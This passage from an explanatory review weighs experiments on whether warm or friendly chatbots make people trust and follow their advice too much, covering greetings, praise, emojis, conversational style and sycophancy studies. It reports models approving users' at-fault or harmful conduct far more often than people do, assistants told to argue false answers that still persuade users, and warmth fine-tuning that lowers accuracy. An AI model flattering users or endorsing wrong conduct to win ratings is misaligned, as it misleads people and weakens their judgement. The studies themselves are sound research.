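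Good communication can remove at least some of this conflict. In a Dutch trial by Cals and colleagues (2009), one of the 13 that Kelley and colleagues pooled, doctors trained in communication skills prescribed antibiotics to 27% of patients with lower respiratory infections, against 54% for doctors without the training. Patients in the two groups were about equally satisfied and recovered about equally well. The training taught doctors to ask about patients' worries and expectations and to explain what antibiotics could do. So patients aren't necessarily less satisfied when a doctor refuses them a prescription, if the doctor takes their concerns seriously. But a system that rewards only star ratings gives doctors no reason to learn these skills when prescribing is quicker.

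### From clinicians to chatbots

Adherence is a sensible goal in medicine because clinicians' advice is usually sound. Researchers count each extra patient who follows advice as a success, and none of these meta-analyses compares the effect of warmth on right and wrong advice. As in the earlier toy example, the same increase in adherence does less good when a chatbot is often wrong. If a warmer manner had the effect that Zolnierek and DiMatteo found for communication training, 12 more users in 100 would follow the chatbot's advice. About 11 of those 12 would be following good advice if the chatbot were right 95% of the time, but only about seven if it were right 60% of the time.

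Warmth may also improve a chatbot's advice less than it improves a clinician's. When a clinician listens well, patients may reveal something that changes the treatment, so the advice gets better as trust rises. A chatbot could draw out such information by asking questions, but the language models in the study of templatic empathy seldom asked any. If a chatbot opens with a validating sentence and then gives the advice it would have given anyway, users have no new reason to believe that advice, even if they feel understood.

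The pressure that Sah and colleagues describe should be weaker with a chatbot. Users usually decide alone, can close the window without offending anyone, and don't cost the chatbot a commission by refusing. This resembles the fifth experiment's private decisions, where compliance was lower. But 42% of choosers who decided alone after a disclosure still took the worse lottery. A chatbot that claims to be hurt or to care how things turn out could also bring back some of the discomfort of refusing.

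A patient has evidence of a doctor's competence besides manner, such as a licence, an examination and perhaps years of earlier treatment. Someone asking a chatbot about a new symptom may have little to go on except how the answer reads. Tone could therefore matter more with a chatbot than in a clinic, but it could matter less if users regard a machine's kindness as a formality. Clinical studies can't show which is true, because researchers can't ethically have doctors give real patients wrong advice in a caring voice. With chatbots, they can vary tone and correctness separately on low-stakes questions and record which answers people accept.

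## Friendly chatbots and reliance on their answers

Several research teams have made a chatbot friendlier and measured how people responded, but few of their experiments could show whether people trusted it more than its accuracy justified. Some asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot without giving them a decision to make. Others recorded decisions but used advice that was neither right nor wrong. The results also conflict. In one experiment, a warmer chatbot persuaded people less. In another, people agreed more with its wrong answers. In others, tone made little or no difference.

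### Greetings in a trivia game

An early experiment in *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a very slight form of warmth, a greeting. Fifty people played a trivia game with two versions of an AI agent. Both versions expressed the same degrees of confidence, but one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Players saw a question, such as the capital of Estonia, and the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer itself. They could rely on the agent or say they would look the answer up later. Relying on a right answer won points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and choosing to look it up scored nothing.

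The greetings raised players' ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but reliance by only 1.7%. The warmest greetings did not always increase reliance the most. "I'm here to help" raised perceived warmth by 26% and reliance by 0.1%, while a more businesslike offer to assist raised perceived warmth by 13% and reliance by 1.7%.

Perceived competence explained reliance better than perceived warmth did. Zhou and colleagues grouped players by how differently they had rated the two versions, then compared the groups' reliance. The correlation with reliance was 0.96 for competence, 0.93 for human-likeness and 0.78 for warmth. When a regression included all three, competence was the main predictor. The correlations are so high partly because grouping averages out most differences between individuals. Players also rated the agents after the game, so some may have called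 an agent competent because they had relied on it.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied warmth and competence directly and found a similar ranking, though they measured trust, not reliance. In their study, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, 58 people chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each quality. Moving from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The same change in warmth raised it by 0.6 points, and nearly all of that rise (0.54) came between minimal and medium.

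Another 57 people interacted with versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed more understanding of the user's state of mind, but did not change detectably when it expressed more shared feeling. If trust stops rising once a chatbot is moderately friendly, extra warmth may add little to people's trust in commercial chatbots, which are already friendly.

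### An assistant that argued against experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested whether a warmer assistant is better at turning people against expert advice. They invented a city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier, so that none of their 407 UK participants would already know about the project. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards they decided and rated their confidence again.

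The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but its style varied in two ways. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version praised the participant's question ("Great question") and added emojis. It either explained its points plainly or used analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. This made four groups of about 100 participants each.

| Assistant's style | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejection |
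|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, with personal analogies | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, with personal analogies | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The neutral assistant without analogies was the most persuasive. Making it warm reduced the fall in confidence by about 7 points (standardised estimate −0.15). When the assistant used personal analogies, the warm version was slightly more persuasive than the neutral one, but the difference was not significant. Averaged over explanations with and without analogies, warmth had no detectable effect (−1.9 points, confidence interval −6.5 to 2.8).

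The negative effect of warmth alone may be partly due to chance. Yazan and colleagues calculated that their sample could reliably detect only standardised effects of 0.20 or more. When a smaller effect is significant in such a sample, its estimated size is often too large. The team suggests that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they tested neither explanation. Length can't explain the result, because the warm and neutral answers were equally long.

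Tone had no visible effect on decisions. Of the participants who had first approved the budget, 57.0% switched to rejection after talking to a warm assistant (86 of 151) and 57.1% after talking to a neutral one (80 of 140). The difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Tone also had no detectable effect on trust, measured either as comfort with relying on the assistant or as belief that it was honest and unbiased.

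The assistant clearly had some influence, since only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget switched to approving it. But every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway. Participants who said they were more familiar with AI terms trusted the assistant less, thinking it less honest and more biased, yet they were more likely to follow it.

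The warm assistant may have had no effect because it wasn't very warm. Its praise and emojis didn't acknowledge users' feelings, and a discussion of a flood budget gives an assistant little reason to do so. Participants rated the warm versions 5.41 for warmth on a seven-point scale and the neutral ones 4.49, above the midpoint of 4. The experiment therefore compared a friendly assistant with a more effusive one. It provides little evidence about replacing a cold assistant with a caring one, or about emotional validation when a user is distressed.

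But weak warmth can't fully explain the result, because similar praise and emojis seemed to affect decisions in an earlier experiment by the same three researchers. The questions in that experiment also had right answers, unlike the flood budget task.

### When half the answers are wrong

In the earlier experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with four possible answers. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 offered an answer to every question, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. One question was which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Some participants saw the right answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others saw a common wrong one, Asian elephants.

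Each participant used either a neutral or a warm chatbot throughout. To keep the content the same, the team had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. Its versions opened with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could check the answers anywhere online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

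When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.030). Someone who would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot half the time would accept one from the warm chatbot about two-thirds of the time. The estimate is imprecise, and the odds could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9 times as high.

When the chatbot was right, the odds were 1.9 times as high with the warm version, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The estimate is almost the same as the one for wrong answers, so the experiment gives little reason to think that warmth works mainly on errors, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise its effect there. The result looks more like the earlier toy example, in which a warmer tone raised trust beyond accuracy by increasing acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

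The evidence for it is still weak. The team had predicted that warmth would increase agreement in general, and their test of all the answers together gave a p-value of 0.077, meaning that if tone made no difference, chance would produce an effect at least this large about 8 times in 100.

Warmth did not detectably lower participants' accuracy, even on questions that the chatbot got wrong. This may be partly because participants who rejected a wrong answer still had to choose from the other three, two of which were also wrong. Some who accepted the warm chatbot's error might otherwise have made a different one.

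When the team asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those gave it as a reason to trust it less. Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking depended far more on the person, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

Participants perceived the warmth as about equally strong in both experiments, rating the warm version 0.88 points higher than the neutral one here and 0.92 points higher in the flood experiment. The results may differ because of the task. Participants in the flood experiment committed to a decision before interacting with the assistant, whereas here they saw the chatbot's answer along with the question. But the results may not conflict, because a five or ten percentage point increase in acceptance from warmth would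 fit within both margins of error.

### The claim about uncertainty

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues suggest another explanation. They write that earlier work found warmth increased acceptance mainly under uncertainty, and that participants in a fictional task with no personal consequences may not have cared much about uncertainty. But the earlier experiment they cite, *The Decision to Verify*, did not vary uncertainty or test whether warmth had more effect on people who felt unsure.

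The team inferred the role of uncertainty from the result for wrong answers. A participant who reads that elephants came first, then finds a website that names dolphins, has to decide which source to believe, and a friendly tone might make them more likely to believe the chatbot. This is plausible because the team chose questions on which online sources conflict. But for the same reason, participants could also find sources that contradicted the chatbot's right answers. A direct test would give some people search results that agree with the chatbot and others results that contradict it, then compare the effect of tone in the two groups.

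### False health information

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar studied a different aspect of style, how conversational a chatbot is. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news article (McVerry, 2026), describes their experiment. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list, received an incorrect answer in a more or less conversational style, and rated the chatbot's credibility.

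Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. This held even for absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar suggest that a conversational style weakens people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch.

The result shows that style can make false claims more believable, which is a concern regardless of its effect on true claims. But it doesn't show that users become worse at telling true claims from false ones, because nobody received correct information for comparison. The ratings also measure trust rather than reliance.

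It is also unclear how much of the effect came from warmth. McVerry describes the more trusted chatbot as conversational or personable, and Sundar points out that such a chatbot seems to tailor its answers to the user's question, though a tailored answer can be cool in tone. McVerry's article gives no effect sizes, so we can't use it to compare the result with the small changes in the trivia game.

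Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to press a verification button to continue, could choose to press one, or saw no such feature. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button to check whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of those who had a choice pressed it.

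People who choose to check may be more doubtful from the start, so the button may not account for all of their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't report its effect separately. The people who most need the button may also not use it when it's optional. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who generally trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other websites, and they were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

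### Trust ratings and a clinical system

In a medical journal in October 2026, two groups of researchers discussed the limits of trust ratings. Zhang and colleagues had tested two versions of a system that predicts cannabis intoxication and explains its predictions. Both versions used the same prediction model, but one also sensed the user's emotions and adapted how it delivered explanations. Users rated this version clearer, easier to use, more reliable and more trustworthy.

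Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, objected that the ratings did not show whether the extra trust was deserved. If the system changed its manner, a stressed clinician might understand a difficult explanation better and so make better use of correct advice, but might also find wrong advice harder to reject. The letter cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy.

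Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) largely agreed in *Authors’ Reply*. They wrote that they had not varied whether the advice was correct, so their data neither showed nor ruled out overreliance caused by empathy. They also argued that clear delivery matters because people may ignore accurate information that is confusing or too technical. But the adaptive version did not always improve delivery. Participants had reported that it sometimes changed the focus of an answer, and some replies were so supportive that they failed to address the clinical question.

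Sorin and Klang describe how to separate better understanding from mere persuasion. Someone who understands an explanation better should accept more correct advice and reject more wrong advice. Someone who is only more persuaded should accept more of both. They recommend giving people correct and wrong advice in both neutral and empathic language, and recording their decisions before and after they see it. Most of the experiments lack at least one part of this design:

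| Experiment | What varied | What participants did | Was the advice ever wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, trivia | Greetings | Relied on the agent or declined | Players never saw the answers |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth, competence and empathy | Rated their trust | Not varied separately |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Praise and emojis; personal analogies | Decided before and after | There was no right answer |
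| Yazan and colleagues, factual questions | Praise, emotional words and emojis | Chose an answer | Half the time |
| Liao and Sundar, health | Conversational style | Rated credibility | Always |
| Zhang and colleagues, clinical system | Adapting to emotion | Rated trust and clarity | Not varied |

Only the experiment with factual questions varied both tone and correctness and recorded what people decided. It did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them the chatbot's, and its questions, such as one about mirrors and elephants, are very different from a diagnosis. Still, participants seemed to agree more with the warm chatbot whether its answers were right or wrong, which is the pattern Sorin and Klang would expect from persuasion.

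### The "20% more likely" figure

In *The role of socio-emotional attributes in enhancing human-AI collaboration*, a review of 108 articles, Kolomaznik, Petrik and colleagues (2024) claim that people are 20% more likely to follow health advice from an empathic AI. They credit the figure to a single earlier study, which they also cite for the idea that an empathic chatbot can seem more supportive than one that only gives medical facts.

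The review doesn't report how many people took part, how many followed advice given without empathy, or whether participants acted on the advice or only said they would. If half the participants would have followed neutral advice, "20% more likely" could mean 60% or 70%. The review reports other effects in the same way, including a 40% increase in trust when an AI responds well to requests, seems human-like and shows what it can do. Without a baseline or a description of what the original researchers measured, the 20% figure is not good evidence about reliance. The review also doesn't report whether any of the advice was wrong.

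### Five days of friendly chat

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, while many people talk to the same chatbot for months. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied slightly longer use in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*. They asked 52 university students in Singapore to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes on five consecutive evenings. The same students spent another five evenings writing a journal, and about half of them did the journaling first.

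Students rated AI as more empathic after the week of chatting than after the week of journaling (68 versus 52 on a scale from 0 to 100). Their trust in AI was almost the same (3.30 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale, p = 0.554). The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.21, so a large increase in trust is unlikely. Students also did not report feeling more dependent on AI.

This result is some evidence that people can find a chatbot caring without trusting it more. But Ho and colleagues compared friendly chat with journaling, not with a neutral chatbot. The students answered questions about AI in general, including whether they could count on it to be correct all the time, and received no specific advice to accept or reject. Also, 27 of them spent a week with the friendly chatbot before their journaling week. Any lasting increase in their trust would have raised their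 ratings for both weeks and partly hidden the effect.

### Assistants that are always wrong

If warmth makes people trust a chatbot too much, they might trust it less as they notice its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from such mistakes, but did not vary warmth. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to use false information.

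In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded students in the fifth conversation.

| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
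|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was sure and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was sure and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Students relied less on a bad assistant only if they received feedback. Without feedback, an assistant that had given four wrong answers persuaded students about as often as one that had given four right answers. The bad assistant's apparent advantage in the last row is small enough to be chance. In the second experiment, students rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as often.

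So if a friendly tone does make people accept more wrong answers, experience may not correct the problem when they never learn the right answer, which could be true of much advice about relationships, careers and long-term health. These experiments also suggest that tone sometimes makes little difference because nearly nine in ten people already adopt the assistant's answer, leaving little room for a friendlier tone to raise that share.

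In the first two experiments, students were very sure of their answers to the questions in the early conversations. In the first conversation, the assistant persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the final questions, where students were unsure, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. People who know little about a subject therefore seem less able to resist wrong advice, but whether a warm tone lowers their resistance further remains untested.

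In the third experiment, assistants that discussed the question persuaded 42% of students, while a message that only stated an answer persuaded 17%. This difference doesn't show that conversational style was responsible, because a discussion also contains arguments. In the fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, even though the AI could not offer a human relationship.

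Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. They did not assign some advisers to flatter and others not to, so this doesn't show that flattery changed anyone's mind. An adviser may be more likely to praise someone who is already starting to agree.

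## Chatbots that take the user's side in personal conflicts

Most experiments on friendly chatbots changed the tone and kept the advice the same, whereas Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) mainly changed the advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, they compared AI replies that approved of a person's conduct in a conflict with replies that condemned it. People who received approval felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends, but they rated the AI more highly. One of their experiments also varied tone, so it is the closest available test of whether warmth or endorsement causes these effects.

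### How often models approve

The team first tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. One contained 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or newspaper columnists had answered. Another had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The third had 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The approval rate is the share of replies that explicitly approve of the user's action, counting only replies that explicitly approve or disapprove.

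On requests for advice, the models' approval rate averaged 87%, 48 percentage points higher than people's 39%. The models also cleared 51% of the forum posters, all of whom commenters had blamed, and approved of 47% of the harmful acts. The headline claim that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans" is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the last number has no human comparison. The claim is also easy to misread as a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user's view, but on requests for advice the models' approval rate was more than twice people's.

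These rates leave out most of the replies. The study's first version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), shows that 57% to 86% of replies to requests for advice, depending on the model, neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. Across all replies, the models approved in about 25% of cases and people in 12%, while the models disapproved in 3% and people in 19%. The models therefore differed from people at least as much in how rarely they disapproved as in how often they approved.

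The forum result is harder to interpret because the team used only posts in which commenters had judged the poster to be at fault. The human approval rate was therefore zero by design, and a model choosing at random with even odds would have cleared half of the posters. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Penn State, told Scientific American that changing the pronouns or tone of such posts can reverse models' verdicts. Calacci thinks the true rate of sycophancy may be even higher, but unstable judgement could also produce many wrong acquittals. Testing the same models on posters whom commenters had cleared would show whether the models err mainly in the user's favour.

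### Three experiments on conflicts

The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four forum conflicts and read an AI reply that either said they were not at fault or agreed with the commenters that they were. One (804 people) also varied the reply's tone, and the other (801 people) varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

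In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o, taking eight turns each. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants then rated how much they were in the right and whether they should apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves, and they also rated the AI. The table shows how many points approval added to or subtracted from each rating. All scales ran from 1 to 7, except trust, which ran from 0 to 7. The first column is for replies in a plain tone.

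| Effect of approval | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
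| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant, but they were smaller in the live chat, where people knew the whole story and had a view of their own. The approving AI invited the user to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving AI did.

This pattern matters for training because developers see how users rate a reply but not how it affects their relationships. If these participants had rated the replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the approving ones would probably have earned more reward, even though they left people less willing to apologise. The preferred replies that *ELEPHANT* examined also tend slightly towards approval.

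A later experiment comes closer to the choices in a preference dataset. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6% as the one they most wanted to keep talking to, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who picked another AI to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice.

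However, more approval doesn't always earn more trust. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) collected about 1,000 valid questionnaires on AI replies to personal conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to effusive, and ratings of trust and competence rose and then fell as approval increased. The more approving replies were also warmer, so the fall could be a reaction to either the approval or the warmth.

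### Tone and endorsement, varied separately

For the tone experiment, Cheng and colleagues prepared four replies to each conflict. They took a reply in which GPT-4o judged the poster not at fault, had the model write a disapproving version, and then had it rewrite both in the voice of a close friend. In one conflict, a man announced his wife's pregnancy to his family three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Both warm replies open with "Hey there", and the disapproving one ends with "I'm here for you" and a heart.

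The next table compares the other three replies with the plain, disapproving one by adding up the 2025 version's separate estimates for approval, tone and their combination.

| Compared with a plain, disapproving reply | Warm, disapproving | Plain, approving | Warm, approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +0.15 | +2.07 | +2.15 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.12 | −1.34 | −1.43 |
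| Quality of the reply | +0.26 | +0.64 | +0.48 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.16 | +0.47 | +0.25 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.41 | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| Intention to return | +0.23 | +0.83 | +0.49 |

The chatbot's endorsement clearly changed how participants judged the conflict, but its tone had no detectable effect. Participants were about as willing to make amends after a friendly reply that blamed them as after a plain reply that blamed them.

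Approval raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points when the tone was plain, but made no difference when the tone was warm, because participants trusted the friendly critic (+0.41) as much as the friendly supporter (+0.39). A warm tone also reduced approval's advantage in rated quality from 0.64 points to 0.22. If these estimates are right, a chatbot can deliver an unwelcome verdict kindly and lose little in ratings, so raters could reward warmth without rewarding endorsement.

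The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about judgement. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the only significant effect involving tone was that warmth reduced the influence of approval on trust in the AI's integrity. The size of that effect is uncertain. The Science article gives it as −0.57, but the 2025 version lists that figure for intention to return. The earlier version gives −0.63 for integrity. The smaller gap in quality could be due to chance.

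The experiment also tested only one kind of warmth, a casual, friendly manner. In both the friendly and plain tones, emotional validation came with approval. The plain approving reply about the pregnancy called the man's wish to share his news "understandable" and told him not to feel guilty, while the plain disapproving one called his actions "poorly thought out". No plain reply validated his feelings while saying he was wrong. The experiment can therefore separate the effect of friendliness from that of endorsement, but it can't do the same for emotional validation.

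The live chat partly closes this gap. Both versions of the AI were instructed to be polite and empathic and to acknowledge the user's feelings when appropriate, and approval still changed people's judgement. But an AI that must treat someone's conduct as unjustifiable may express less sympathy, so the two versions may not have been equally warm.

*FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy test designed not to penalise empathy, already includes 50 pairs of better-matched replies. Both replies in a pair have the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reaches the warranted conclusion and the other sides with the user regardless. *ELEPHANT*'s measure of emotional validation flagged both replies in 48 of the pairs, so it detected the warmth but not the difference in advice. Researchers could test the effect of endorsement, with warmth held fixed, by showing people these pairs and recording their trust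 and their judgement of the conflict.

### Approval compared with what?

None of the three experiments had a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without a neutral condition, the results can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. An ordinary chatbot rarely tells users that their behaviour was morally unacceptable, so the gap between its usual reply and a more balanced one may be smaller than the gap in the table.

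Ibrahim and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, did use a neutral AI, with a second step that removed validating language from its replies. The sycophantic AI scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (a standardised difference of 0.54) and for making people feel validated and recognised (0.73), but no higher for useful information. In a separate preregistered study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

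That null result doesn't directly contradict the Science experiments, because people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more. But it suggests that some of the original effect may have come from the disapproving AI. Since the neutral AI's replies lacked validating language as well as approval, the higher emotional support scores can't be attributed to endorsement alone.

### Community verdicts as a standard of accuracy

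Personal conflicts rarely have one right answer, so researchers need a substitute for accuracy. For the forum posts, Cheng and colleagues used the verdict in the top-rated comment. This has some merit because the commenters have no stake in the conflict and other readers have voted for the comment. Models over-approved by this measure, and also when the team used crowdworkers' judgements instead.

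But one popular comment doesn't show how many people agree with it, and everyone on the forum has heard only the poster's side. Deciding who is to blame also doesn't settle what advice would help. Someone who behaved badly may already know it and need to hear how to put things right.

The four imagined conflicts may be especially debatable, because the team picked posts on which GPT-4o disagreed with the commenters. In one, a wealthy relative gives a cousin's 14-year-old daughter a designer ring and handbag, and the girl's mother feels shown up. In another, a 15-year-old tells her mother's family that her aunt "actually raised" her. Reasonable people could decide that either the relative or the 15-year-old did nothing wrong. When participants trusted the approving reply more, they were trusting a minority view that was not necessarily mistaken.

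The live chats had no outside verdict on who was at fault. The team deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, in which either side could have a case. The AI's verdict was fixed before the user typed anything, so it carried no information about who was at fault. Better weighing of their case therefore can't explain why participants trusted the approving AI more, although approval may have been the fairer verdict more often. This is probably the study's best evidence of unearned trust, and it doesn't depend on Reddit.

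Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's point that people are also likely to flatter each other in real relationships, and that comments from strangers may not reflect this. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point", since users expect different things from an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defended strangers' judgements as a fair standard for a system that many people regard as neutral, and left open whether friends would agree with the user more or less often.

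This dispute affects the claim that models approve too often. It matters less for the experiments, because the effect of approval doesn't depend on how often friends give it.

### Trust, influence and later acts

Approving replies raised both participants' trust and their certainty that they were right, but the added trust may not explain why they changed their minds. Participants trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more when they believed a person, rather than an AI, had written the reply. Yet this belief had no detectable effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

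Warning labels produced a similar split. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the live chat with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to the approving AI. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong lowered trust in its integrity by 0.18 standard deviations and in its ability by 0.11. Participants' sense of being in the right fell by only 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to 0.19, slightly more than the smallest effect the team considered meaningful (0.15), so the label may help a little. It did not change how understood and cared for participants felt, and the team suggests that the AI may influence people through this feeling. The study had no disapproving AI for comparison, so it isn't a replication of the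 original result.

The Science experiments did not measure whether participants actually made amends. The questions about amends were about what participants "should" do, which measures a sense of obligation more than a plan, and the conflicts in the live chat were already in the past. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read disapproval from the AI apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. But participants never sent these messages, and they were instructed to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, just after the AI had told them which they were.

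In the longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups held 12 AI conversations each, and a fourth used no AI. Users of the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the neutral AI did. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent about as much time with other people.

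## Training models to sound warm: the Oxford experiments and their critics

In the experiments on personal conflicts, researchers decided in advance what the AI would conclude, so a warmer tone couldn't change its verdict. But a model trained to sound warm writes its own answers, which may become less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to be warmer and found that they made more mistakes. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues attribute much of this kind of decline to the extra training itself, because their models declined about as much when the training didn't change their tone.

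### Making five models warmer

The Oxford team used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies. The examples came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. The team chose 1,617 conversations, spread evenly across types such as factual questions, creative requests, coding, advice and refusals. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 replies to be warmer, with instructions to keep their meaning and facts. The researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

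They trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on these rewrites and tested each model after two passes through the data, when its warmth had nearly stopped rising.

Warmth in this study includes emotional validation as well as a friendly style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the first version of the paper, prints the rewriting instructions, which told GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". A model trained to have a therapist's warmth might behave differently from the Oxford models, since Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 endorsed users' views more as a close friend than as a therapist.

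The Oxford team measured warmth with a formula that compares how likely a text is to follow "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues found that this formula agreed with people only 31% of the time about which of two replies was more empathic. It scored "OK." above a three-part message of sympathy, perhaps because it favours short texts. But people who rated the replies for the Oxford team also found the trained models warmer, so the models did become warmer, though the formula may misjudge by how much.

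### More errors, especially with sad or mistaken users

The tests used questions with known answers. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the team reworded as questions about a relative. A fourth set covers conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models gave open-ended answers, which GPT-4o graded.

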